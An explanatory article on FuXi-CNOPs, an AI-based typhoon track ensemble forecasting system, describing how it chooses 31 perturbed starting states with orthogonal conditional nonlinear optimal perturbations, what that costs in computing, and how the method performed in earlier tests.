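# FuXi-CNOPs: a Chinese AI system for forecasting typhoon tracks

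## What was announced, and what a track forecast involves

FuXi-CNOPs is a computer system for forecasting the paths of typhoons. A typhoon is a strong tropical cyclone, a rotating storm, over the western North Pacific; in the Atlantic it is called a hurricane. The system runs FuXi, an AI weather model from Fudan University in Shanghai, 31 times from slightly different descriptions of the current weather to produce a set of possible tracks. Duan Wansuo's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Atmospheric Physics built it with Li Hao's team at Fudan and Han Wei of the China Meteorological Administration's modelling centre.

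The researchers presented FuXi-CNOPs to the press on 29 July 2026. Duan told the newspaper Global Times that forecasters have to predict a typhoon's possible deviations as well as its most likely track (Du 2026, *Chinese researchers develop AI-driven system to improve typhoon track forecasts*). According to the researchers' account in Xinhua's *AI-powered system increases accuracy in predicting typhoon tracks* (2026), the system identifies the areas where small errors affect the storm's movement most, and the changes to the starting weather that would alter the track most. This method is called orthogonal conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations, or O-CNOPs. The team reported that in 91 forecasts of 62 past storms, the system's track errors were up to 32.33% smaller than those of the leading European system, which uses 51 runs, and a score for the whole range of predicted positions improved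 by up to 29.2%.

In *A Synergistic Approach*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) call the system FuXi_CNOP. The journal *Advances in Atmospheric Sciences* received their manuscript on 11 November 2025, and they posted a preprint on 26 February 2026. A conference abstract with the same title, by Duan and Li (2026), was online by mid-March. The journal received the revised manuscript on 16 March and accepted it on 24 April. On 2 August, five months after the preprint, 许 (2026) reported in *“AI+物理”破解台风预报“黑箱”*, an article for the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, that the paper was already online and would be the cover article of a print issue.

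After publication, Global Times changed "AI-driven" in its headline to "AI-physical", the wording in an archived copy of the page, *Chinese researchers develop AI-physical ensemble forecast system to improve typhoon track forecasts* (2026). Li and colleagues use "AI-driven" in their abstract. Both labels have some basis, since a neural network makes the forecasts and the method for choosing its starting states comes from the mathematics of atmospheric dynamics.

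### What carries a typhoon along

A typhoon is carried mostly by the broad wind around it. Meteorologists call this wind the steering flow and estimate it by averaging the wind over a deep layer of the atmosphere. Li and colleagues use the layer between the 850 and 250 hectopascal pressure levels, roughly 1.5 to 10 kilometres up. The storm also drifts slowly towards the pole and the west by itself, because the effect of the Earth's rotation on moving air changes with latitude, but over a few days the steering flow usually matters far more.

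In the western North Pacific, the main feature of that flow is the subtropical high, a large region of high pressure over the ocean. Air circulates clockwise around it, so a typhoon on its southern side travels west, towards the Philippines, Taiwan or southern China. If the typhoon reaches the western edge of the high, it can turn north and meet the westerly winds of the middle latitudes, which carry it towards Korea, Japan or the open Pacific. How far west the high extends on a given day can determine which country the storm hits.

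This is why a small error in the starting state can become a large error in the track. Suppose that the steering wind in a forecast is wrong by half a metre per second and stays wrong by exactly that much. The forecast storm then separates from the real one by 43 km a day, which makes 216 km after five days. But the error in the wind does not stay the same size. The atmosphere is chaotic: two nearly identical states drift apart, and the difference between them feeds on itself. If the wind error doubles every two days, a rate of the order that meteorologists often quote for large-scale weather, the distance between the two storms after *t* days is

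*d*(*t*) = *e*₀ × (2 / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/2) − 1),

where *e*₀ is the initial error in the wind, here 43 km per day. That gives 52 km after one day and about 580 km after five. The first day's forecast looks almost as good as it did with the constant error, while the fifth day's is nearly three times worse.

Track forecasts can go wrong more suddenly than this smooth formula suggests. When a storm is near the edge of the high, a slight difference in the wind may determine whether it continues west or turns north. Typhoon In-Fa made a similar turn in 2021, swinging abruptly north while moving west. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *用O-CNOPs方法改进异常台风路径集合预报的可靠性*, cite it as an example of the unusual tracks that cause operational forecasters the most trouble. 许 notes that different models' tracks for the same storm can be several hundred kilometres apart.

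The Shanghai Typhoon Model, one of three regional typhoon models in operational use in China, provides some practical evidence that the starting state is important. In 2024 its operators switched the source of its initial conditions from the American global model to the high-resolution European one. The track forecasts improved substantially, according to *Machine Learning (ML)–Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models* (2025). Track error is the distance along the Earth's surface between the storm's forecast centre and its actual centre at the same moment. The model's mean track error 120 hours (five days) after the start of the forecast was nevertheless 501.4 km, a little more than the distance from Hong Kong to Xiamen.

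Cutting an error of 501.4 km by 32.33%, one of the percentages in the announcement, would reduce it by about 160 km. This is only a rough guide, because the error figure comes from a single regional model. Agencies' official forecasts usually have smaller errors, since forecasters weigh several models against one another. Errors are also much smaller one day ahead, where the same percentage would amount to a few tens of kilometres at most.

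### Why forecasters want many tracks

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period, each from a slightly different starting state or with slightly different model settings. Each forecast is a member, and the one that starts from the unaltered best estimate of the weather is the control forecast.

Suppose a typhoon might reach a coastal city in three days, and the city would suffer badly if the centre passed within 100 km. Evacuating costs one unit of money and failing to evacuate before a hit costs ten, so evacuating is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a hit is above 10%. If a single forecast shows the centre passing 180 km to the east, officials with no other information might reasonably decide not to evacuate. But if 7 of the 31 tracks in an ensemble forecast come within 100 km, the estimated chance of a hit is 23%, and they should evacuate even though a miss is still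 more likely.

Guangdong evacuated 715,351 people when Typhoon Noul struck a few days before the announcement, according to a story linked from Du's report. 胡 (2026), in *人工智能预报新系统让台风路径预判更靠谱*, describes ensemble forecasts as the core scientific basis for evacuation and flood control.

The 23% is only useful if the ensemble is honest about its own uncertainty (a loose way of putting it, but there is an exact one). Forecasters first compute the ensemble mean, the average of the members' latitudes and longitudes at a given time. They then compute the spread, which measures how far the members lie from that mean:

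spread = √[ (1/*N*) Σ |*F*ᵢ − *F̄*|² ],

where *N* is the number of members, *F*ᵢ the position of the storm in member *i*, *F̄* the mean position, and the bars stand for distance over the Earth's surface. In a reliable ensemble the spread matches, over many forecasts, the typical error of the mean. If the members of the imaginary city's ensemble had huddled too closely together, all 31 tracks might have passed between 150 and 210 km to the east. The estimated chance of a hit would have been zero, and the officials would have had no hint that the forecast could fail. An ensemble with too much spread errs the other way and sends people from their homes too often.

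The ensemble mean can serve as a single best forecast. Averaging cancels some of the members' errors, so over many storms the mean tends to be closer to the actual track than a typical member is. But it can mislead for an individual storm. If half the tracks go west and half turn north, the mean runs between them, along a path that no member predicts.

### Forecasts from physics

For decades, weather services have made forecasts with numerical models of the atmosphere, which apply the equations of fluid dynamics and thermodynamics to data from instruments on the ground, at sea, in the air and in orbit (reviewed in Luo, 2026). The observations are unevenly spread, and there may be few direct measurements of wind over a tropical ocean. Weather services therefore blend the observations with a recent short forecast to estimate temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional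 grid. This process is called data assimilation, and its result is called the starting state.

A supercomputer then solves the equations forward in steps of a few minutes. Processes smaller than a grid box, such as individual thunderclouds, need approximate formulas. The Typhoon Committee's *Annual Operating Plan 13* (2025), a report for the intergovernmental body that coordinates typhoon forecasting in the region, notes that such models need vast computing resources and often represent these processes in limited detail. The output is a series of weather maps. A separate program then finds the centre of the storm on each map, typically the point of lowest pressure inside a rotating wind field, and joins these points into a track.

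Li and colleagues compared their system with the Integrated Forecasting System Ensemble Prediction System (the IFS ensemble), which is run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. The ensemble's 51 members are a control forecast and 50 others, whose starting states ECMWF varies in two ways. The first uses singular vectors, which are the changes to the starting state that grow fastest under a linear approximation, where doubling the initial change doubles the result. The second runs the data assimilation many times with slightly altered inputs, so that the differences between the results reflect how uncertain the state of the weather remains given the observations.

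The IFS ensemble also perturbs the model itself. While each member runs, random numbers modify the effects of its approximate formulas for clouds, turbulence and similar processes. The members' tracks therefore diverge because of uncertainty about both the initial weather and the model, whereas FuXi-CNOPs represents only uncertainty about the initial weather. Version 48r1, which ECMWF introduced in June 2023, runs the ensemble on a grid of about 9 km, down from about 18 km, with 137 vertical levels.

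### Forecasts from past weather

An AI weather model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It has no equations of motion written into it. Instead, its developers fit the numbers to decades of weather records. They repeatedly give the network the state of the atmosphere at one time, compare its output with the state that followed, and adjust the numbers to reduce the difference. To make a forecast, they give the finished network today's weather, and it computes the weather a few hours later. They feed each result back in to get the next step.

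Training an AI weather model takes a lot of computing, but running a forecast with it afterwards takes little. Researchers cited in Tuoi Tre News' *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies* (2026) describe FuXi and a handful of other models as much faster than conventional systems, and as equal or better on some measures of accuracy. The speed makes large ensembles practical. A run of an AI model and a run of a physics-based one take such different amounts of computing that the comparison between 31 members and 51, which several news reports presented as a saving in computing, is a poor guide to the difference.

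Most of these networks, including FuXi, were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by running old observations through a single modern data assimilation system, so that every hour of every year has a complete global map made in the same way. AI models trained on ERA5 therefore depend on physics-based modelling, even though they contain none of its equations. They also inherit ERA5's weaknesses. Its grid is too coarse to resolve the core of a typhoon, and its storms are often weaker than the real ones. This affects a storm's position much less than its strength. Du reports that better intensity forecasts are one of the remaining goals of Duan's team.

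Researchers judge a track forecast against the storm's best track, an estimate of where its centre was every few hours. Meteorological agencies produce this after the storm is over by reviewing all the satellite images, radar and other measurements, including those that arrived too late for the forecasters. Li and colleagues take their best tracks from IBTrACS, an international archive that gathers them from the agencies. Best tracks have errors too, particularly for weak storms without a clear eye, but these are small compared with the errors in forecasts made several days ahead.

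FuXi forecasts weather over the whole globe in six-hour steps, using a grid with a spacing of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 km from north to south. It uses 70 variables at each of the 721 × 1,440 grid points. Most are quantities such as wind and temperature at 13 pressure levels, from near the ground to the stratosphere, and the rest describe surface conditions. The network receives both the current state and the one from six hours earlier, so its input includes information about how the weather is already changing. Together, the two states contain about 145 million numbers.

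A five-day forecast takes twenty steps and a fifteen-day forecast takes sixty. Small errors accumulate when a network repeatedly works on its own output, so FuXi's developers used a cascade of three networks, each tuned for a different five-day stretch. The first covers typhoon forecasts of up to 120 hours. The developers trained the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. In their own 2023 evaluation, its general weather forecasts were comparable to the ECMWF ensemble mean even fifteen days ahead, and Li and colleagues call it the first AI model to do so well. But the evaluation covered global weather maps, where a misplaced typhoon hardly affects the score.

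FuXi is also deterministic, so the same input always produces the same forecast. To get 31 different tracks without altering the network, a team has to supply 31 different starting states. It could create these by slightly raising or lowering any of the 145 million numbers in the input, but most such changes would barely affect where the typhoon ends up, and an ensemble made from them would have far too little spread.

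## How the system chooses its 31 starting states

FuXi-CNOPs searches for the few small changes to the starting state, called perturbations, that affect the storm strongly. A conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation, or CNOP, is the change to today's winds and temperatures that would make the forecast winds around the typhoon differ most from those in the control forecast half a day later. The change can be anywhere on Earth, but its total size is limited, which is the "condition" in the name. "Nonlinear" means that the calculation uses the complete forecast model, not the linear approximation behind singular vectors.

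*A Review on Development, Challenges, and Future Perspectives of Ensemble Forecast* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Mu Mu, Duan and Wang. But an ensemble needs many perturbations, and in 2016 Duan and Huo extended the method to produce a series of them, each at right angles to the ones before, hence the "orthogonal" in the method's name.

### What the search maximises

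Let *x*₀ be the starting state and *δx* a change to it. Let *M*(*x*) be the weather that FuXi forecasts for a time τ after it starts from a state *x*. The first CNOP is the *δx* that makes

*J*(*δx*) = *S*[ *M*(*x*₀ + *δx*) − *M*(*x*₀) ]

as large as possible, subject to the condition

*G*(*δx*) ≤ *ε*.

*G* measures the size of the change at the start, and *S* measures the difference between the two forecasts at the end. Li and colleagues define them as

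*G* = average over the whole globe of [ *u*² + *v*² + (*c*ₚ/*T*ᵣ) *T*² ],

*S* = average over the storm's area of [ *u*² + *v*² ],

where *u* and *v* are the differences in the eastward and northward wind and *T* is the difference in temperature. Both averages also run over FuXi's 13 pressure levels. The constant *c*ₚ is the heat capacity of air, 1005.7 joules per kilogram per degree, and *T*ᵣ is a reference temperature of 270 kelvin. Their ratio, about 3.7, puts temperature and wind on the same scale, so that a change of 1 °C counts as much as a change of 1.9 metres per second in the wind.

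Temperature appears in *G* but not in *S* because the winds largely determine where a tropical cyclone goes, a reason given in an earlier study with FuXi, *Improving Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Skill Through Assimilating Target Observation* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025). The search cannot maximise the storm's displacement directly, because it needs a quantity that varies smoothly with the starting state, and a storm's position comes from a separate tracking program that picks a point off a map. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026), which also computed CNOPs in FuXi, used an energy measure for this reason. The substitute is imperfect, since a perturbation that strengthens the storm without moving it also changes the wind and scores well.

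The storm's area is a box that contains its initial position and entire track, plus 5 degrees on every side (about 550 km to the north and south). The paper does not specify whether this is the forecast track or the storm's actual track, which affects how fair the test is. A storm that travels 20 degrees of longitude and 15 of latitude gets a box of 30 by 25 degrees. The search compares the two forecasts after only 12 hours, when such a storm has covered a small part of its route, so much of the box is sea that the storm will reach days later. Wind differences there count as much as differences at the storm's centre.

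Li and colleagues set τ to 12 hours, which is two FuXi steps, and *ε* to 0.21 joules per kilogram. They chose these values, and 31 members, after testing how the settings affected the forecasts. The same values appear in the February preprint. The starting state *x*₀ is itself a 12-hour forecast that began from ERA5, to imitate real conditions, in which forecasters do not yet have a reanalysis of the current weather.

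### How large a change 0.21 joules per kilogram is

The limit *ε*, 0.21 joules per kilogram, almost certainly applies to *G*, the mean squared change, although the paper's notation applies it to the square root of *G*. A joule per kilogram is the same as a metre squared per second squared, which is the unit of *G*, whereas the square root of *G* would be in metres per second. (Strictly, an energy would also have a factor of ½, which the paper omits.) A change spread evenly over the globe could be up to √0.21, or about 0.46, metres per second if it were all in wind, or about 0.24 °C if it were all in temperature.

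The search doesn't have to spread the change evenly. If it all goes into the wind over 1% of the globe, an area equal to a square about 2,260 km on each side, the limit there is √21, or about 4.6 metres per second. That is the difference between a light breeze and a moderate one, and if it persisted, it would easily be enough to send a typhoon somewhere else. If the notation is read literally, both wind speeds would be a little less than half as large.

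Two other studies suggest that the squared reading gives sensible sizes. In 2025, Li and colleagues capped the average at 0.3 joules per kilogram but classed places as sensitive where the local value exceeded 10, equivalent to a wind change of 3.2 metres per second. So they, too, had local changes of several metres per second under a small overall average. Pu and colleagues used a limit of 0.4, including the factor of ½, over a region covering about a tenth of the globe. This allows a wind change of 0.89 metres per second throughout the region, which they describe as close to the estimated errors in real starting states. If FuXi-CNOPs put its whole allowance into the same region, the change would be 1.48 metres per second. That is two thirds larger, but a starting state taken from a 12-hour forecast should also have larger errors than one made directly from observations.

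### Climbing the gradient

The perturbation consists of two wind components and a temperature at more than a million grid points on each of 13 levels, or about 40 million numbers. Improving a trial perturbation requires knowing how *J* would respond to a slight change in each number. These responses make up the gradient of *J*, which points in the direction in which *J* increases fastest. Computing the gradient by changing one number at a time would take 40 million runs of FuXi for a single improvement.

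Automatic differentiation computes the whole gradient at once, with a few times the computation of one forecast. FuXi is a long chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, and each has a known derivative. The software, PyTorch, records these operations while the forecast runs. It then works backward through the record to the starting state, multiplying the derivatives together by the chain rule of calculus. Developers train neural networks with the same procedure, but they use the gradient to adjust the network, whereas FuXi-CNOPs keeps the network fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the starting state.

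Most physics-based models don't have this built-in feature, so their developers have to write an adjoint model, a separate program that traces sensitivities backwards through the equations. Pu and colleagues note that writing one takes a lot of time and resources. The search follows these steps.

1. Add a random perturbation to *x*₀. Starting from no perturbation at all would fail, because *J* is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.
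2. Run FuXi forward for two steps, subtract the control forecast and compute *J*.
3. Obtain the gradient ∇*J* by automatic differentiation.
4. Move the perturbation a short way uphill: *δx* ← *δx* + *α*∇*J*, where *α* is the length of the step.
5. If *G*(*δx*) is now above *ε*, shrink the whole perturbation by the factor √(*ε*/*G*), which brings it back to the limit.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when further rounds bring no real improvement.

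The 2026 paper refers to the 2025 study for the gradient calculation. In that study, the search stopped after 50 rounds or once the largest entry in the gradient fell below 10⁻⁶. Pu and colleagues ran 200 rounds with a more elaborate rule for the direction and length of each step. They also removed from the gradient any patterns smaller than about 2 degrees, because a weather model does not reliably represent features only a few grid points across.

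Researchers have also used the method for the opposite purpose. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) applies it to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, changing the starting state to bring the forecast closer to ERA5. The paper reports that the gradients become more complicated as the forecast gets longer, with problems appearing beyond five days. A 12-hour search is well below that limit.

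### From one perturbation to 31 forecasts

Running the same search again might simply lead to the same answer. To get a second perturbation, Li and colleagues restrict the search to changes at right angles to the first. Two perturbations are at right angles if the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers is zero, with suitable weights for area and for temperature. The third has to be at right angles to the first two, and so on. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … are the perturbations already found, a standard way to enforce the rule is to subtract from each trial the part that points along them:

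*δx* ← *δx* − Σ (⟨*δx*, *p*ₖ⟩ / ⟨*p*ₖ, *p*ₖ⟩) *p*ₖ,

where the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum of products. (The formula in the paper requires each perturbation to be at right angles to the entire space of the earlier searches. Taken literally this would leave nothing to find, but the accompanying text makes the meaning clear.) Each search covers a smaller set of possibilities than the one before, so the later perturbations can grow no faster than the earlier ones, provided that every search finds the true maximum.

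Li and colleagues compute 15 perturbations this way. They add each one to the starting state to make one member and subtract it to make another. With the control, that gives 1 + 2 × 15 = 31 starting states. They do both because the real error could have either sign. For example, the wind north of a storm in the starting state might be 2 metres per second too strong or, just as easily, too weak. Each pair also cancels out, so the average of the 31 starting states equals the control.

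### Singular vectors and bred vectors

ECMWF's singular vectors come from the same maximisation, but with a linear approximation *L* in place of the full model *M*. This approximation is accurate for very small changes to the control forecast. The fastest-growing perturbations are then the leading eigenvectors of *L*ᵀ*L* (once the measures of size are built into *L*), and standard linear algebra methods find them together with their growth rates. The limit on size does not affect the pattern, because a perturbation in a linear model grows by the same factor whatever its size. Chen and colleagues credit the method with considerable success in operational forecasting, but point out that it cannot fully capture nonlinear processes.

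Bred vectors need no optimisation. A forecaster runs the model some hours ahead from two slightly different states, takes the difference between the two forecasts and scales it back down to its original size. The forecaster then adds the scaled difference to the latest starting state and repeats the process. After several cycles, the patterns that have been growing dominate the difference. The method is simple and takes little computation, and the American weather service formerly used it for its ensemble. However, it identifies patterns that grew over the past few days, and these may not keep growing. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Improve the forecast reliability of unusual tropical cyclone tracks*, the English version of their study of abrupt turns, that ensembles of bred vectors often have too little spread to include the actual track.

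A made-up atmosphere with only two numbers shows how a CNOP can differ from a singular vector. Suppose that the forecast turns a perturbation (*a*, *b*) into

(3*a*, *b* + 3*b*²),

and that the limit is *a*² + *b*² ≤ *ε*². (Here *ε* limits the length of the perturbation, to keep the arithmetic simple.) When the perturbation is tiny, 3*b*² is negligible, so *a* triples while *b* stays as it was. Linear theory therefore puts the whole perturbation into *a*, whatever the limit.

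The full model gives the same answer as long as *ε* is below 2/3. Putting the whole perturbation into *a* produces a difference of 3*ε*, while putting it all into a positive *b* produces *ε* + 3*ε*², which is smaller. No mixture of the two does better. Above 2/3, a positive *b* produces the larger difference. At *ε* = 1, for example, *b* = +1 grows to 4, while *a* = +1 or −1 grows only to 3. An ensemble with only one pair of perturbations would then get a different pair from each method. Adding a second pair would remove the difference in this example, but a real ensemble can include only 15 of about 40 million directions.

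For the subtracted twin, *b* = −1, the forecast gives −1 + 3 = +2, so this perturbation grows less than either choice of *a*. In a linear model, the twin of an optimal perturbation would also be optimal. FuXi-CNOPs gets half its perturbed members by subtraction, without a separate search, so only the other half are strictly optimal.

The twins in the example also end up on the same side of the control forecast, at +4 and +2, so their average is +3. If growth were linear, the members of every pair would move equally far in opposite directions, and the average of all 31 forecasts would equal the control forecast. The mean track of an ensemble built from such pairs can therefore be better than the control track only because of nonlinear effects, including any that arise in locating the storm on the weather map.

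Because CNOPs grow nonlinearly, forecasters cannot mix them the way ECMWF mixes its singular vectors. ECMWF creates members from random mixtures, which is reasonable if each part of the mixture grows independently. In the example, halving the best perturbation gives *b* = 0.5, which grows to 1.25 rather than 2, half of the original 4. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) makes this point about real CNOPs and criticises a score that several studies of the method have used. The score measures how well a linear combination of the forecast differences can reproduce the actual error, but such a combination no longer corresponds to any single starting state.

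Unlike the linear calculation, the gradient search can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest. Suppose that it starts at full size with *b* = 0.3. The uphill direction from there leads to *a*, and the search stops at a growth of 3 without reaching the higher peak at *b* = +1. With 40 million numbers, nobody can check all the other local maxima. Pu and colleagues did compare their CNOPs with random perturbations of the same size, and the CNOPs grew more for all 12 storms they studied. This makes a very poor local maximum unlikely, but it does not prove that the perturbations are the best possible.

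### The choice of a 12-hour window

Nonlinear growth may not matter much over 12 hours. With a short window and a small size limit, FuXi-CNOPs could be in the same position as the example below its threshold of 2/3, where CNOPs and singular vectors coincide. Pu and colleagues found clear nonlinear effects in FuXi, but over five days. When they raised the size limit for Typhoon Chanthu from 0.1 to 0.8, the best perturbation grew stronger and its pattern changed, spreading to regions far from the storm. Under linear theory, only its strength would have changed. The storm's displacement after five days rose from less than 400 km to about 1,600 km.

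Li and colleagues did not run FuXi with singular vectors, so their paper cannot show how much the nonlinear calculation adds in this system. Zhang and colleagues compared O-CNOPs with singular vectors in WRF, a physics-based model, and O-CNOPs performed better, though the window was only six hours.

| Study | Model | Window | Limit on size | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | FuXi | 12 hours | 0.21 J/kg, global average | 15 pairs |
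| Li and colleagues, 2025 | FuXi | 24 hours | 0.3 J/kg, domain average | 1 |
| Pu and colleagues | FuXi | 120 hours | 0.4 m²/s², regional average with factor ½ | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | WRF | 6 hours | 1.8, in a measure that includes humidity | 10 pairs |

It is also unclear whether the short window suits FuXi-CNOPs, which is supposed to help most with forecasts several days ahead. In the experiments on Chanthu, each perturbation displaced the storm most at about the time for which Pu and colleagues had optimised it. The 24-hour perturbation pushed the storm north during the first two days, but the storm's track then moved closer to the control track again. The five-day perturbation kept deflecting the storm westwards.

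This doesn't necessarily count against FuXi-CNOPs, because its designers wanted a set of forecasts that covers the likely errors, and the largest deflection on day five may be a poor guide to those. The box around the whole track also gives weight to regions that will matter later. Still, the choice of 12 hours rests on trial and error, since the theory guarantees the fastest growth only up to the end of the window. A longer window would also take more computation, as each round of a five-day search has to go forwards and backwards through 20 FuXi steps, ten times as many as in a 12-hour search.

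### What the method costs

Li and colleagues write that FuXi-CNOPs "achieves unprecedented computational efficiency". Duan told 许 that using 31 members where ECMWF uses 51 was like doing more precise reconnaissance with fewer troops. The main text of the paper doesn't give running times or the number of search rounds. The 2025 study also describes its search as efficient without reporting how long it took.

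By a rough estimate from the settings, choosing the starting states takes nearly 90% of the computing. This assumes that each search takes 50 rounds, the maximum in the 2025 study, and that going backwards through the network takes twice as much computing as going forwards, a common rule of thumb. Each round then takes as much computing as six ordinary FuXi steps, two for the forecast and four for the gradient, so the fifteen searches take as much as 4,500 steps. The 31 five-day forecasts take another 31 × 20 = 620 steps. The total of 5,120 steps would be enough for 256 ordinary five-day forecasts. With 200 rounds per search, as in the work of Pu and colleagues, the total would be enough for 931.

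The number of members is therefore a misleading measure of computing, even among AI ensembles. Li and colleagues object that an earlier FuXi ensemble, which made its perturbations from older forecasts, needed an impractical 2,000 members. That is about 65 times as many as FuXi-CNOPs has, but on the estimate above they would take only about eight times as much computing. A fair test of efficiency would compare the 31 chosen members with some 250 from a method that needs less computing per member.

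FuXi-CNOPs very probably needs much less computing than ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble, because FuXi is so fast. According to the 2025 study, AI weather models are several orders of magnitude faster than physics-based ones. If a FuXi forecast takes a thousandth of the computing of a physics-based forecast, the whole of FuXi-CNOPs, including the searches, takes about a quarter of the computing of one physics-based member. The 51-member IFS ensemble would then take about 200 times as much computing as FuXi-CNOPs, or about 55 times as much if each search took 200 rounds. However, the IFS ensemble covers the whole world's weather in a single set of runs, whereas FuXi-CNOPs needs a new set of searches for every storm, so its computing triples when three typhoons are active at once.

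Waiting time could be a bigger obstacle than the total amount of computing. A weather service with 31 graphics processors can run all 31 forecasts at once, but it has to run the searches one after another, because each depends on the results of earlier ones. If a FuXi step took one second, the forecasts would be ready in 20 seconds and the searches in 75 minutes. Zhang and colleagues faced a worse version of this problem with WRF. They computed their perturbations on a coarse 60 km grid and transferred them to the 30 km forecast grid, and they say the amount of computing required is a barrier to using finer grids. They point to a method by Ma and colleagues that computes O-CNOPs in parallel, which has so far worked in an idealised model.

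As 许 reports, FuXi-CNOPs needs no additional training of a very large model, because its search works with FuXi as it stands. FuXi-ENS, a related ensemble model, instead generates perturbations with a module that developers have to train first, and probably again when the forecast model changes substantially. *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model* (2025) describes this module as a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that learns a probability distribution from data. The perturbations are random draws from that distribution. Developers can apply the O-CNOPs search straight away to a new version of FuXi, or to any other model that supports automatic differentiation.

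However, training happens only once, while the searches must be repeated for every forecast. Once trained, a module like the one in FuXi-ENS can produce a new perturbation in a single pass, where FuXi-CNOPs may need dozens of rounds. Avoiding the training is clearly worthwhile for a research group testing 91 past forecasts, but a weather service that issues several forecasts a day for years might use less computing overall with a trained module.

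## Earlier experiments with the same method

The searches take up most of the computing in FuXi-CNOPs, so their value depends on how much better their perturbations are than those from simpler methods. Researchers can test this by changing only the perturbations and keeping the forecast model and starting data the same. Duan's group has run such tests since 2016, first in a toy model of the atmosphere and then in two physics-based weather models.

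### A toy model and one typhoon

In 2016 Duan and Huo tested O-CNOPs in the Lorenz-96 model. This model consists of 40 numbers in a ring, like readings of one weather quantity around a circle of latitude. Each number *X*ⱼ changes at the rate

(*X*ⱼ₊₁ − *X*ⱼ₋₂) *X*ⱼ₋₁ − *X*ⱼ + *F*.

The product lets neighbouring numbers affect one another, the term −*X*ⱼ damps each number, and the constant *F*, set to 8 here, keeps the system moving. Small errors grow in this model much as they do in the atmosphere, but a forecast takes almost no computing. O-CNOPs produced better ensembles than singular vectors. Duan and Huo suggested that the advantage might be greatest when initial errors grow quickly, as they may in violent weather.

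Huo and Duan (2019), in *The application of the orthogonal conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations method*, then tried the method on Typhoon Matsa, which hit the Chinese province of Zhejiang in August 2005. They used MM5, an older American regional model, on a 60 km grid, and made a single five-day forecast that began two days before landfall. Each ensemble had 11 members, a control and five pairs. The rivals were singular vectors and a hybrid that replaced only the first singular vector with a CNOP. Huo and Duan scaled all the perturbations to the same size and tried three sizes. The control forecast had an average track error of 311 km over the five days, and the ensemble means had these errors:

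| Limit on size | O-CNOPs, all members | O-CNOPs without an outlier | Singular vectors | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 J/kg | 302 km | 295 km | 308 km | 313 km |
| 1.2 J/kg | 291 km | 269 km | 302 km | 325 km |
| 2.7 J/kg | 293 km | 269 km | 295 km | 291 km |

The main result is the 269 km in the bottom row, a 13.5% improvement on the control. Huo and Duan got this by leaving out one member whose track departed from the control much more than the others did early in the forecast. A forecaster could apply the same rule in real time, since it doesn't require knowing where the storm went. With all 11 members, the improvement is only 5.9%, and at the largest size O-CNOPs are 3 km better than singular vectors and slightly worse than the hybrid. The hybrid result includes its own outlier because removing it would have removed the CNOP.

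Comparing the methods at equal size may also be unfair. The error of the singular vectors fell with each increase in size, so they might have done better with a higher limit. The toy model was also an unreliable guide to how the hybrid would perform. The hybrid beat singular vectors in the toy model, but for Matsa it did worse than the control at two of the three sizes.

### Five storms in the same model

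In *Ensemble Forecasts of Tropical Cyclone Track with Orthogonal Conditional Nonlinear Optimal Perturbations*, Huo, Duan and Zhou (2019) added four more storms that struck China: Bilis (2006), Sepat (2007), Morakot (2009) and Fungwong (2014). They made one forecast per storm, again with 11 members, and compared O-CNOPs with singular vectors, bred vectors and random perturbations. At the largest of the three perturbation sizes, O-CNOPs gave the smallest average errors three, four and five days ahead.

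The ensemble forecasts did not improve on the control one day ahead. By then the ensemble spread could reach 275 km, while the control's average error was 126 km. Smaller perturbations reduced the one-day error but made the later forecasts worse. Huo and colleagues therefore recommend small perturbations for forecasts of less than about three days and larger ones beyond that. A system that issues a single five-day forecast has to compromise between the two.

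The results also differed greatly between storms. O-CNOPs did best for Matsa, Sepat and Morakot, while bred vectors did slightly better for Fungwong. For Bilis, no method improved on the control, and O-CNOPs did worst. Huo and colleagues suggest that their perturbations were too large for this storm, and reducing the size did shrink the error considerably. They also suspect that much of the error came from the model itself, and better starting perturbations can do little to correct that kind of error. The strongest CNOP for Bilis grew to 82 in their energy measure, compared with 279 for Matsa, so the Bilis forecast was less sensitive to its starting state.

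The paper reports that the overall advantage of O-CNOPs is statistically significant at the 99% level. However, the test counts every six-hourly position as a separate sample, which turns five forecasts into roughly a hundred samples. A forecast that is 300 km off after 90 hours will usually be far off after 96 hours too, so the effective sample size is much closer to five. Huo and colleagues call their results only indicative.

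### Storms that turn sharply

The group then moved to WRF, a more advanced regional model. In *Using the Orthogonal Conditional Nonlinear Optimal Perturbations Approach to Address the Uncertainties*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2023) ran it on a 60 km grid with storms that included Megi (2010) and Tembin (2012). O-CNOPs gave a more accurate ensemble mean and better probability forecasts than singular vectors and bred vectors. They also looked for the time window, limit on perturbation size and number of ensemble members that worked best.

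*Improve the forecast reliability of unusual tropical cyclone tracks using ensemble forecasts* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used the same settings for the group's most demanding test in a physics-based model. The five storms chosen had all veered by more than 45° to the right or 30° to the left within 12 hours, thresholds that Chinese forecasters use. In the western North Pacific, turns this sharp have a probability of less than 2.8% to the right and less than 8.7% to the left. The storms were Megi, Tembin, Hinnamnor (2022), Khanun (2023) and Saola (2023).

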